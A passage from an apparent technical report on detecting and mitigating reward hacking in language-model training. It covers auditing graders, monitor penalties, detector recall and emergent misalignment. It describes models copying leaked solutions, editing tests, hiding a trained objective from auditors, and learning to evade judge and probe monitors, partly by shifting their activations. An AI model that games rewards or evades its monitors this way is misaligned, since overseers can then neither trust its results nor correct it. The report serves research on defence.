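| Medical, friendly closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | no alarm |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | no alarm |

The search agent's estimates were off by 120 steps in total, and 82 of those came from the format run, where the habit grew so gradually that step 383 is still inside the interval. Claude Code was off by 274 steps with Opus and by 198 with the search agent's model, so the search procedure seems to matter. Showing the simple monitor the scores didn't help, since it still missed three runs. The search agent cost about five cents per run.

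All six runs contained hacking, so the results give no false-alarm rate. Two other runs had no hacking and would have been a natural test. The agent can also misidentify a habit even when it correctly finds when the habit began. A second version put the onset of medical self-praise at step 459, one step early, but described the problem as a format template, so a developer who used that description to repair the grader would fix the wrong thing.

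### Four teams and a hidden objective

In the exercise behind *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, auditors examined a finished model to work out what its training had taught it, whereas the methods so far examine a grader or a training run. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. It then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them. The model also began to exploit the other five, which showed that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Anthropic also trained it to hide this aim when questioned.

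The four auditing teams knew none of this. To succeed, each team had to trace a particular habit to the model's beliefs about reward models and list more than 90% of the 52 errors.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Hours with someone working | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Interpretability tool | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Interpretability tool and prefilled replies | 11 | 31 |
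| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no interpretability tool | Prefilled replies and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | None | 14+ | 70+ |

The interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. Team 1 entered a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours and found an active feature related to errors in reward models, which led the team to the invented documents. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's replies, as if the model were making private notes, and let it continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and a made-up Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the data.

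Team 4 found less than 15% of the model's trained habits. The team could have found the answer by asking the model directly about the Oxford study, which would have led it to list all 52 errors. But without the training data, the team couldn't rule out simpler explanations, such as direct training on each habit.

The times are weaker evidence about the tools than they seem. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team, but one member solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most colleagues were awake, and Anthropic made that person a separate team. The researchers also found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced the interpretability tool in the fastest solution. Most importantly, about one in 10,000 documents in the data stated the answer. A real grader's errors would more likely appear as a slight bias across thousands of scores, with no document that describes them.

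Wang and colleagues' search agent addresses part of this problem. It infers the grader's errors from changes in the answers, so it needs no document describing them, and it gives a date as well as an explanation. Its task was easier in another way, though, because nobody had trained the policy to conceal what it was doing.

### When the second judge shares the first one's errors

Many of these methods, like the quarantine rule of Choubey and colleagues, depend on a second judgment of quality. If both judgments come from language models, they may contain the same mistakes.

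*Rubric Dropout* (2026) sensibly checks its training judge against a stronger judge from another model family. Every 20 training steps, both judges grade the same answers to unfamiliar prompts, and the paper treats a growing gap between their scores as the sign of hacking. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't create or hide a growing gap, because the bias shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

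A judge that always scores 0.1 too high doesn't distort the change in average score over training, but a judge that favours a habit can, because the policy can adopt the habit. Suppose the training judge adds 0.2 to any answer that praises itself, and the share of such answers grows from 10% to 90% while quality stays the same. The average score rises by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If a second judge adds only 0.05 to these answers, its average rises by 0.04, and the gap between the two judges' averages grows by 0.12. If the second judge also adds 0.2, both averages rise by 0.16 and the gap doesn't change, so the hacking looks like a real improvement.

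The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows the limit because the same model served as both judges. Any bias the model already had is in both scores and cancels out, so the gap between them is 0.5 times the share of answers that earned the bonus. This arrangement is useful for studying a planted bias, but in a real audit it would hide the errors that matter. The researchers did compare the clean judge with human scores at 24 sampled steps and found an average difference of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

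An outside benchmark can also miss reward hacking. The model that learned to praise itself on the instruction-following task scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without the bonus. But it scored higher than that model on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, by 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hacked style happened to match the judge's preferences.

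*Checking the Checkers* describes a more worrying case, in which policies trained against judges that reason before scoring fooled both those judges and the stronger judge meant to represent true quality. An auditor who trusted either judge would therefore have reported a success. The policies' win rate on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard reached 89.6%.

Using a judge from another model family makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, because developers train many models on similar text and similar human preferences. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that shared errors remain possible with its own panel of judges, even though it drew the panel from other families and calibrated it against medical and science experts.

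An auditor can measure the overlap before training by giving both judges 1,000 answers with known faults. If each judge accepts 10% of them and their errors are independent, about 10 answers will get past both. If the judges make the same errors, 100 will, and the second judge adds no protection. The faulty answers should include flattery, false claims and invented citations as well as bad formatting. Training can still lead the policy to errors that aren't in the set, so the auditor also needs some human scores.

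## Reviewing attempts while training runs

A grader that withstood every attack before training can still reward hacks later, because the policy keeps changing and gaining new skills. A model that has become better at searching a file system may find a cached answer that it would have overlooked a week earlier. The policy also makes far more attempts than any attacker. The Chinese company Xiaomi, for example, trained its MiMo-V2.6 models on 25,088 attempts per update. Someone therefore has to keep reading the policy's attempts throughout training.

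### From a sample to a repair

A review during training can follow this routine:

1. At fixed intervals, draw a random sample of the attempts that earned reward, and add attempts at tasks whose pass rate has suddenly jumped.
2. Have a cheap monitor flag suspicious attempts. Send some unflagged attempts to the reviewers too, because the monitor will miss some hacks.
3. Have a person or a stronger model confirm each flag from evidence, such as the commands that the policy ran.
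4. Find what made the exploit possible, such as a leftover file or an open network route, and search the other environments for the same fault.
5. Repair the environment and attack it again before it returns to training.
6. Decide what to do about the reward. If the policy hasn't yet learned from the attempt, the developer can withhold the reward. Otherwise the developer has to choose between training on and returning to an earlier checkpoint.

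The sample should come from rewarded attempts because hacks are concentrated there. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences trained 27-billion-parameter models on several kinds of task at once. In one early run, the model used leaked reference code in 12.33% of its attempts at adding features to software, but 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. A reviewer would expect to find two or three such hacks in 20 random attempts and eight or nine in 20 rewarded ones.

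The two percentages also imply that at most 29% of all attempts earned a reward (12.33 / 42.84), and that at most 16% or 17% earned it honestly. A chart of the reward would have made the model look almost twice as good as it was. The leaked code was in places such as build folders, copies of the source code and package caches. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against tampering.

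### Xiaomi's audits of MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes most of this routine for two models, Pro with about a trillion parameters and Flash with 310 billion. Coding made up 68% of the training tasks. When asked to fix a bug in an open-source project, the models often looked for the published fix instead of working one out. They installed a newer release of the project, downloaded its current source code, or read the history of the bug report. In one attempt to fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the model copied the whole project to inspect the relevant files in the latest version.

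Xiaomi first tried to change the model's behavior. It collected cases of hacking from early experiments and wrote training examples in which the model identifies its faulty reasoning and returns to the task as stated. It then cleaned the environments by removing build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches that could reveal a solution. It also deleted all project history from after the bug and blocked access to outside copies of the fix.

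A separate "hack agent" then searched the cleaned environments for remaining exploits, using the exploits Xiaomi already knew as a starting point. It found many that Xiaomi had never seen in training and that the cleaning didn't cover. Xiaomi fixed these and ran the agent again, repeating the process as it found more, until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

Xiaomi regularly audited trajectories offline throughout training, after the attempts had ended, and used the findings to clean the environments further and restrict access. For many of the coding tasks, a second model also reviewed attempts before the policy learned from them. This grader received all the attempts at a task together, with their patches and test results, and could read the code and run its own tests. If the evidence confirmed that an attempt depended on an outside or leaked answer,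 the system set that attempt's reward to zero.

*MiMo-V2.6* reports that the logged share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. This is the developer's own count. Nobody outside Xiaomi has checked it, and it leaves out any hacks that the reviewing model missed. Even a 2% share of the 25,088 attempts in each update would be about 500 hacks.

The review also had gaps. The zero-reward rule covers copied answers, so a patch with a special case for the tested input might not trigger it. The grader examined only groups in which some attempts passed and others failed. If all 16 attempts at a task passed by copying the same leaked fix, the grader wouldn't examine them. For most tasks, a different filter would drop the group from training, so the policy wouldn't learn from it. The leak would still go unnoticed unless an offline audit found it.

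It is hard to say which defence kept the count low. Xiaomi compared coding runs with and without the reviewing model, and found that policies trained without it increasingly suppressed errors, relaxed validation checks and changed settings specific to the evaluation. This suggests that the review helped, but Xiaomi gives no hacking rates for the comparison. The reviewing model also gave more credit to better solutions, which could account for some of the improvement. Xiaomi's 2% isn't comparable with the 12.33% in *MACO-RL*, which was measured on one type of task before the developers removed the leaks.

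### What happens to a flagged attempt

Setting a hack's reward to zero can discourage the hack as well as withhold credit, because the training algorithm compares each attempt with the others in its group. Suppose 16 attempts at a task include four honest passes, two hacks that pass, and ten failures. A pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. The table shows each attempt's reward minus the group average, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt.

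| Response to the two hacks | Honest pass | Hack | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.63 | +0.63 | −0.38 |
| Set the reward to 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Deduct 2, leaving −1 | +0.88 | −1.13 | −0.13 |
| Discard the attempts | +0.71 | no effect | −0.29 |

Giving a hacked attempt a reward of zero discourages the hack as much as an ordinary failure. A larger penalty discourages it more, but also makes a false alarm more harmful. Discarding the attempt neither encourages nor discourages the hack.

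A penalty equal to the reward for a pass has the same effect on a hack as setting the reward to zero. But if the monitor wrongly flags an honest attempt that failed, the penalty pushes its reward below zero, while setting the reward to zero leaves it unchanged. This matters for interpreting the experiments, which mostly used penalties of this size.

### Penalties and discarding compared

Two studies by the same three researchers compare these responses on a small model, Qwen3-4B. In the main environment, the model solves programming problems and can cheat by writing its own version of the function that runs the tests. The environment includes the function's name but no suggestion to replace it. In the earlier study, *Steering RL Training* (2025), the model tried this in 0.09% of attempts before training and hacked 79% of the time after training without a monitor.

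The later study is *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026). Both studies tested two kinds of monitor, an AI judge and a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's activations). Their results seem contradictory because the studies were designed differently.

| | *Steering RL Training* | Wong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
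| Runs per setup, each with a different random seed | 3 | 10 |
| Training steps | 200 | 400 |
| Data used to train the probe | Hacks from the same environment | Deception and sycophancy from other sources |
| Judge's instructions | Named this exploit | Described hacking in general |
| Probe accuracy | 80% during training | 76% before training |
| Judge accuracy | About 50% during training | 86% before training |
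| Result of a penalty based on the probe | No run learned to hack | Most runs learned to hack |

The first study's monitors were set up to look for a known exploit. That is realistic after a developer has confirmed a hack and wants to suppress it, but not when the exploit is still unknown. The second study's basic setup is closer to the latter case, and its results are more reliable because it included more runs.

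In *Steering RL Training*, penalizing flagged attempts prevented hacking more reliably than discarding them. Only one run with a penalty ended with a hacking rate above 20%, compared with four runs that discarded attempts. With the judge as monitor, the model learned to hack in two of the three runs that discarded attempts. The judge caught about 85% to 95% of hacks but also flagged much honest work, and the resulting models were worse at programming.

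Discarding flagged attempts can fail even when the monitor is mostly right. In one run, the probe flagged more than half of the attempts, leaving so few that the hacks it missed had a large influence on the update. Even with a perfect monitor, hacking gradually rose to 0.9%. The policy kept trying to replace the tests in solutions that were correct anyway, which didn't count as hacking. Penalizing flagged attempts with a perfect monitor kept hacking close to zero. But at the same monitor accuracy, discarding reduced programming ability by an average of 2.3 percentage points less than penalizing did.

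### How good the monitor has to be

Wong and colleagues compare the expected rewards for hacking and for honest work. A passing answer earned 3.5, an answer that ran but failed earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. When hacking began to spread, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time. Against a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the calculation is:

- Hacking: 0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8
- Honest work: 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

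Honest work therefore pays better. The same arithmetic gives a general rule for a penalty equal to the reward for correctness, if every hack passes the tests:

share of hacks flagged − share of honest attempts flagged > 1 − honest success rate

If honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, honest work earns more reward than hacking only when the share of hacks flagged exceeds the share of honest attempts flagged by more than 0.65. Before training, the judge flagged 67.3% of hacks and 3.5% of honest attempts, a difference of 0.64. The probe's difference was only 0.41. By this estimate, hacking earned slightly more reward than honest work under the judge and much more under the probe, even before the policy had adapted to either.

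But the rule doesn't fully explain the failures. Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping correct labels. One that was right 70% of the time had a difference of only 0.40, yet it suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors. The policy can learn to cause a real monitor's errors, but random errors have no pattern to exploit.

The rule also explains why easier tasks help, since a higher honest success rate lowers the standard the monitor has to meet. On the hardest set of problems, all ten unmonitored runs learned to hack. On the easiest set, only six did, and hacking began about 70 steps later. Extending the runs on the easy set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so easier problems seem to prevent some hacking as well as delay it.

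### When policies learn to hide

Training against a monitor can teach a policy to hide its hacking. If some hacks escape the penalty more often than others, training makes those hacks more common. This can happen even if the policy has no access to the monitor and no information that it exists.

Hacks came to look more legitimate when the judge was used. The share that included a section after the code explaining the approach rose from 5% without a monitor to 29% with the judge, and the share that printed neatly labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. The judge missed hacks with these features slightly more often, although it was instructed to ignore explanations and look at what the code did. Each correlation was very small, so no single feature explains the evasion.

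The policy changed in two stages that made its hacks harder for the probe to detect. It first used kinds of hack that the probe had always been bad at recognising. After hacking had become common, the policy's activations also shifted, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have with the original model's activations. This second change is more worrying because it can't be seen in the text, and it could weaken other tools that read activations.

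The way a developer uses the monitor affects the risk. Wong and colleagues found that light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking, while stronger ones suppressed it but shifted the activations more. With the strongest penalty, which rose with the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Discarding flagged attempts prevented the shift completely, though some runs still hacked in ways the probe couldn't recognise. With judges instead of probes, discarding had no advantage.

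A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked as a monitor during training. Qwen3 235B and the more capable GLM 5.1 scored almost the same on a fixed test, at 85.7% and 85.2%. But the policy trained with GLM 5.1 as its monitor ended up solving 19.4% of new problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the policy trained with Qwen3 235B. A developer choosing a judge should test it on hacks from late in a monitored run, after the policy has had time to adapt.

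A policy that learns to evade the judge used in training can also evade a second judge that never affects the reward. In three runs, the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%. On the same responses, accuracy fell by between 30% and 34% for three judges that the policy had never trained against.

Wong and colleagues applied their findings to two other environments. They made the monitors more sensitive, added easier tasks, and either used a stronger judge or discarded the attempts the probe flagged. In a medical chat environment that rewarded agreeing with patients' wrong guesses, these changes reduced such agreement by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the flaw. The more sensitive probe had flagged 48% of honest answers in a test before training, but performance fell by just 1.2 points because the system only discarded flagged attempts.

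In the other environment, the reward gave too much weight to detail in short biographies, and the model learned to invent facts. The improved judge reduced this hacking by 86 points, and the improved probe reduced it by only 9. Even with the judge, only 32% of the model's claims were correct, compared with 49% for a model trained on a well-balanced reward. So a monitor that suppresses an exploit doesn't necessarily make up for a badly designed reward.

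### Stopping the run and going back

Neither study tests what happens when a developer stops the run. Zero rewards, penalties and discarding attempts all affect future updates, but a habit the policy has already learned stays until further training removes it.

The calculation at the start of this report, which uses invented numbers, gives an idea of how long that could take. In it, an exploit grew from 0.1% to half of all attempts in 106 updates. If the developer then repairs the grader so that the exploit earns nothing, and honest attempts still succeed 30% of the time, the exploit's log-odds fall by 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 per update. Its share takes about 153 updates to drop to 1%. The share was last at 1% around update 36, so returning to a checkpoint from then would discard only 70 updates, many of which had mainly reinforced the exploit.

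Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is attractive when an exploit has become common and a clean checkpoint exists, as was the case when Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Mythos Preview. If the exploit is still rare, repairing the environment and continuing training is probably more efficient. Either way, the developer has to repair the environment before resuming training, or the policy will learn the exploit again.

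### Why leftover hacking matters

Even a small amount of hacking may matter while a model is still improving at its tasks, because there is some evidence that the habit can affect behaviour well outside them. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack the company's own training environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce this with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they report that the hacking was easy to reproduce but the misalignment was inconsistent.

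Both teams told their models about the exploits before reinforcement learning could reward the models for using them. In one version, the prompt described three ways to cheat on programming tests and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on invented blog posts, news articles and other documents that described the exploits. Golechha and colleagues used about 70,000 such documents and four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

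All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the exploits, but only the two Olmo models did with documents alone. The table shows how often these models gave misaligned responses in four kinds of test, with two runs per model.

| Model and run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | General questions | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 65.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 2.5% | 12.8% |
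| Olmo 7B, second | 39.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 25.0% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 15.0% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

The published averages are too low. They equal the sum of the four tests' rates divided by six, the number of tests before the team dropped two as unsuitable for open models. Dividing by four gives 19.3%, 15.0%, 9.4% and 8.6%. But any average is misleading here, because most of the misalignment comes from the test about framing a colleague.

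The misalignment may also have had causes other than hacking. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than a copy trained the same way with the exploits disabled. For Olmo 7B the difference was less certain, because the copy had also become more misaligned. Training on the documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, increased misalignment in two of the four models. Anthropic had found no such effect in its own experiment.

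Several features of the replication make it hard to apply to a commercial training run. The models saw the invented documents without the text that would normally surround them, and there were only three exploits, few enough for a model to memorise. For most results, the team chose a checkpoint from just after hacking had peaked. Developers can therefore conclude little from the experiment about a run in which hacking stays below 2%. It does give them a reason to test a model for wider misalignment whenever an exploit has become common, even if they have since repaired the environment.

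The evidence on preventing this spread is mixed too. *Steering RL Training* cites Anthropic's finding that penalties based on a perfect monitor reduced the spread. Anthropic also had success with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that using it isn't disobedience. Golechha and colleagues tried six prompts on Olmo 7B, and the models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of framing colleagues and disrupting monitors. They trained only one model per prompt, so this is weak evidence against the method.

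Their most useful result for a reviewer is that models trained with a drift penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, more often wrote reasoning about solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. This happened even though no monitor had ever penalised them for mentioning hacks. The result comes from a few runs, and the team doesn't claim to have established the cause. A reviewer who reads only the reasoning could approve such an attempt, so the review has to include the submitted code and the commands the model ran.

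## Measuring what a hack detector misses

A monitor that reviews attempts during training can report only the hacks it finds, so Xiaomi's figure of under 2% leaves out any hacks the monitor missed. To estimate how much hacking took place, an auditor also needs the monitor's recall, the share of real hacks that it flags. Recall is hard to measure on a real training run because nobody has a complete list of the hacks in it. Researchers therefore test detectors on attempts where they already know whether a hack occurred, either because people labelled the attempts or because the researchers planted exploits and logged every use.

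### What TRACE means by a detection rate

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) present TRACE, a set of 517 coding trajectories, in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. Of these, 268 contain hacks from a list of 54 categories and 249 are honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them all, including the simulated user and tool calls. It was instructed to write hacks that develop gradually and honest trajectories that take some thought to recognize as honest. Three software engineers reviewed the results and accepted about 81%.

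The best detector, GPT-5.2, reached a detection rate of 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it compared several. The paper's methods section defines the detection rate as macro F1, the average of the F1 score for recognising hacks and the F1 score for recognising honest work, although in places the paper describes the 63% as the share of all hacks found.

That makes the figures hard to interpret. With TRACE's mix of hacks and honest work, a detector that labeled every trajectory honest would score about 33%, and one that guessed at random would score about 50%. A detector with no false alarms would score 45% by catching only one hack in eight, and 63% by catching about 35% of hacks. A detector that caught 63% of hacks would score 63% only if it also flagged about 37% of honest trajectories. These conversions are approximate because the group tests varied the mix. One model,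 Claude Opus 4.5, raised no false alarms on single trajectories but missed most of the hacks.

The detectors were much better at naming mechanical hacks, such as changed tests, than hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information. In some of the explanations, which Deshpande and colleagues read, detectors often excused a hack because the simulated user had accepted the result or because the agent had disclosed the shortcut.

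### Why EvilGenie gives a better result

A model judge did far better in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026). *EvilGenie* gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems in a folder that also held the test script and most of the test cases, so an agent could copy the expected answers or edit the tests. Judges read each problem and the agent's final program. The study compared seven judges on 308 submissions from two agents, including 12 hacks.

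On problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 as judge missed no known hack and wrongly flagged one honest program. Across all problems, including the nine with faulty or overly narrow tests, it missed 2 of the 12 hacks (16.7%) and flagged about 1% of honest work. With so few hacks, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 55% to 95%. The count of misses may also be too low, because people reviewed the submissions that at least one method had flagged and only spot-checked the others. A hack that every method missed would probably count as honest work.

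Held-out tests, which the agents never saw, added little. Across the study's three agents, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks, three used a shortcut that worked only for some inputs, and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Some shortcuts passed the held-out tests too. Some agents also hard-coded a few answers but still failed the visible tests, so an auditor who examines only passing work would miss those attempts.

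Much of the difference from TRACE comes from the kinds of hack. A table of expected answers is easy to spot in a short contest program, whereas the hacks in TRACE are buried in conversations of about 26 turns and include subtler faults, such as code written to satisfy a style measure. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in large codebases. They also cite METR's results for longer tasks, where a judge missed the same share of hacks (16.7%) but flagged 4.6% of honest attempts.

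Newer detectors have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive models on six public datasets, including TRACE and MALT, METR's collection of agent runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right 93.4% of the time overall, but 82.5% of the time on TRACE and MALT together. Even if it judged every MALT run correctly, its accuracy on TRACE alone would be at least 68%, so TRACE is no longer as hard as the original scores suggest. But the four strongest models with complete results had recall 25 to 28 points lower on TRACE and MALT than on the other four datasets. A single pooled score would hide this drop in the data that most resembles real agent work.

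A trained detector can do better on examples from the datasets it was trained on than on examples from a new one. When Quan and colleagues trained a small model on examples from all six datasets, it ranked a new hack above a new honest attempt 99.7% of the time. When they left TRACE out of the training data and tested the model on it, the figure was 74.2%. An auditor should therefore check whether a detector's test examples came from the same source as its training examples.

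### What the detector gets to read

How many hacks a detector catches can depend heavily on the evidence it receives. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the hacks from their attack on command-line tasks, using a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs. It caught 82% of hacks when it could read the attacker's full reasoning, 62% after the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove open mentions of hacking, and 44% when it saw only the commands and their outputs. The honest runs' average score was the same in all three tests, which suggests that they kept their full reasoning throughout, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

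The trajectory alone may not contain enough evidence to identify a hack. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a small test in which a model saw the task, the trajectory and the result, but not how the grader reached it. The model missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, which is worse than guessing. The grader's code shows which actions could affect the score, and the grading records show whether they did. A detector should have both where possible.

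A detector can also flag the right attempt for the wrong reason. HackBench, a test in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), guards against this by numbering every command in an AI research agent's trajectory and asking the detector to identify the ones that make up the hack.

### Honest failures and unfamiliar exploits

Honest failures are a useful test for a detector because they can leave the same gap between score and achievement as a hack. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task that produces both hacks and honest failures. An agent must match orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete.

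Suppose there are six orders. One agent handles three correctly and deletes the other three from the list. Another keeps all six and marks them complete, but makes mistakes in three. Both score 100%, though each handled only half the orders correctly. To tell them apart, the labelling program replays each attempt and undoes the suspected manipulation. When it restores the deleted orders, the first agent's score falls to 50%. The second agent deleted nothing, so its score stays at 100% and the attempt counts as an honest failure. The labels come from running code, which matters because model judges also made many mistakes about whether repairs had worked.

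On 60 attempts by a small model, the main version of a Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite detector caught 9 of 14 exploit attempts and flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. Two simple rules that check for the known exploits caught all 14, also with one false alarm. Changing the instructions for a weaker detector, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, didn't make it reliable. One version caught 13 exploits but flagged 20 honest failures, and another flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 exploits.

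The more worrying result came from an exploit that neither the rules nor the instructions mentioned: the agent added easy, irrelevant orders to the list and completed them, which raised the completed share. Gemini flagged none of 25 such attempts, even with instructions that defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. It usually described the extra orders accurately but didn't classify them as manipulation. The Llama detector flagged all 25, but its explanations cited actions the agent hadn't taken, such as deleting orders. All 25 attempts came from one script, so the result may not extend to other exploits, but it does show that recall on known exploits can poorly predict recall on new ones.

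### Planting exploits and logging their use

Planting exploits removes the need for a judge. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a small file system to 21 text games and hid four kinds of exploit in it: a file with the solution, a bug in the game's code, a file with the opponent's instructions, and a file that could change what the opponent was told. Software checks every action and records any use of an exploit.

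Twelve models played sets of three games. On average, they used an exploit in 17.2% of sets, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Rates also varied widely by type of exploit. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sets but tampered with them in only 5.7%. In separate experiments, models generally cheated more on harder games, and a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again in later games played with its memory intact.

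In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder named "admin" and logged every time an agent opened or changed these files. Each agent attempted the tasks under five sets of instructions. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

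| Agent's model | No warning | Told to avoid hacks | Warned of a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

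The condition in the second column is probably the most realistic for an unknown exploit, because a developer who doesn't know about a fault can only forbid cheating in general. Every model still opened the files in more than 10% of its runs in that condition.

Each flag records a real use of a planted file, but agents may also have used exploits that nobody planted. The rates are therefore lower bounds on hacking, but only in these environments, since others may not have a solution in an open folder. Four of the models also took two other tests of hacking. They hacked at most 2% of the time on EvilGenie and 78% to 100% of the time on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task and an honest solution can't pass.

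A logged access is not necessarily cheating. The folder's note described the files but did not forbid reading them, so an agent that had not been warned broke no explicit rule by doing so. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it. Whether that counts as a hack depends on the definition in the audit's scope.

Another way to plant exploits is to give each task a weak grader and a secure one, and count a hack whenever only the weak grader accepts the answer. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems built this way, with 26 kinds of exploit. In one training run, many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak grader had missed. Using a log of specific actions to identify hacks avoids this mistake.

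An auditor can test a detector by comparing its flags with the hacks recorded in logged runs. The share of logged hacks that the detector flags is its recall for those exploits. Runs without a logged hack may still contain other exploits, so a person should check any of these runs that the detector flags before counting it as a false alarm.

### From flags to a rate of hacking

Suppose a training run produces 10,000 trajectories, and 200 of them (2%) are hacks. Assume the detector catches 63% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. The first rate is TRACE's best score, treated here as a recall, and the second is close to METR's false-alarm rate. TRACE's results don't support combining the two, since a detector with both rates would score about 78% on TRACE, above the best score of 63%.

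| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 126 | 74 | 200 |
| Honest attempts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 616 | 9,384 | 10,000 |

The detector's precision is 126 / 616, or about 20%, so reviewers would find about four false alarms for every real hack. On a test set that was half hacks, the same detector would have a precision of 93%. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a training run where hacks are rare. Reducing false alarms would help reviewers more than improving recall. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise precision to 56%, while raising recall from 63% to 100% instead would raise it only to 29%.

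The share of flagged attempts, 6.2%, is also three times the true rate of hacking. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct it:

rate of hacking = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.0616 − 0.05) / (0.63 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is correct. But when hacks are rare, the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the auditor assumed 4% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 3.7%, and at 6% it would be 0.3%. Having people confirm the flags is safer than relying on the formula.

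The second calculation applies when a sample contains no flags. If the detector flags none of 300 randomly chosen trajectories, the 95% upper bound on the flag rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. A detector that catches 63% of hacks would produce that flag rate if 1% / 0.63, or about 1.6%, of trajectories were hacks. So the 10,000 trajectories could contain as many as about 160 hacks even if the sample has no flags.

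This calculation ignores false alarms. The bound still holds, because false alarms could only add flags. But the detector in the table would wrongly flag about 15 of 300 honest attempts, and would flag none in only about one in five million samples of that size. In practice, the calculation fits a review in which people check each flag and confirm none. The 63% must then be the recall of the whole procedure, with any real hacks that the reviewers wrongly clear counted as misses.

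### When training breaks the assumptions

The bound assumes that the auditor drew the trajectories independently and at random from the period it covers. Attempts at the same task often share an exploit, such as a leaked file. If the auditor read all 16 attempts at each of 19 tasks, the 304 trajectories might be closer to 19 independent observations, and the bound on the flag rate would be about 15% instead of 1%. Drawing each attempt separately from the whole run avoids this problem.

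It also assumes that recall is the same for the policy's hacks as for the test examples, and training is most likely to break this assumption. If the detector's flags reduce the reward, the policy learns the hacks that the detector misses, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments. Even if the detector never affects the reward, recall can fall when developers repair every exploit it finds, because only the exploits it can't recognise remain.

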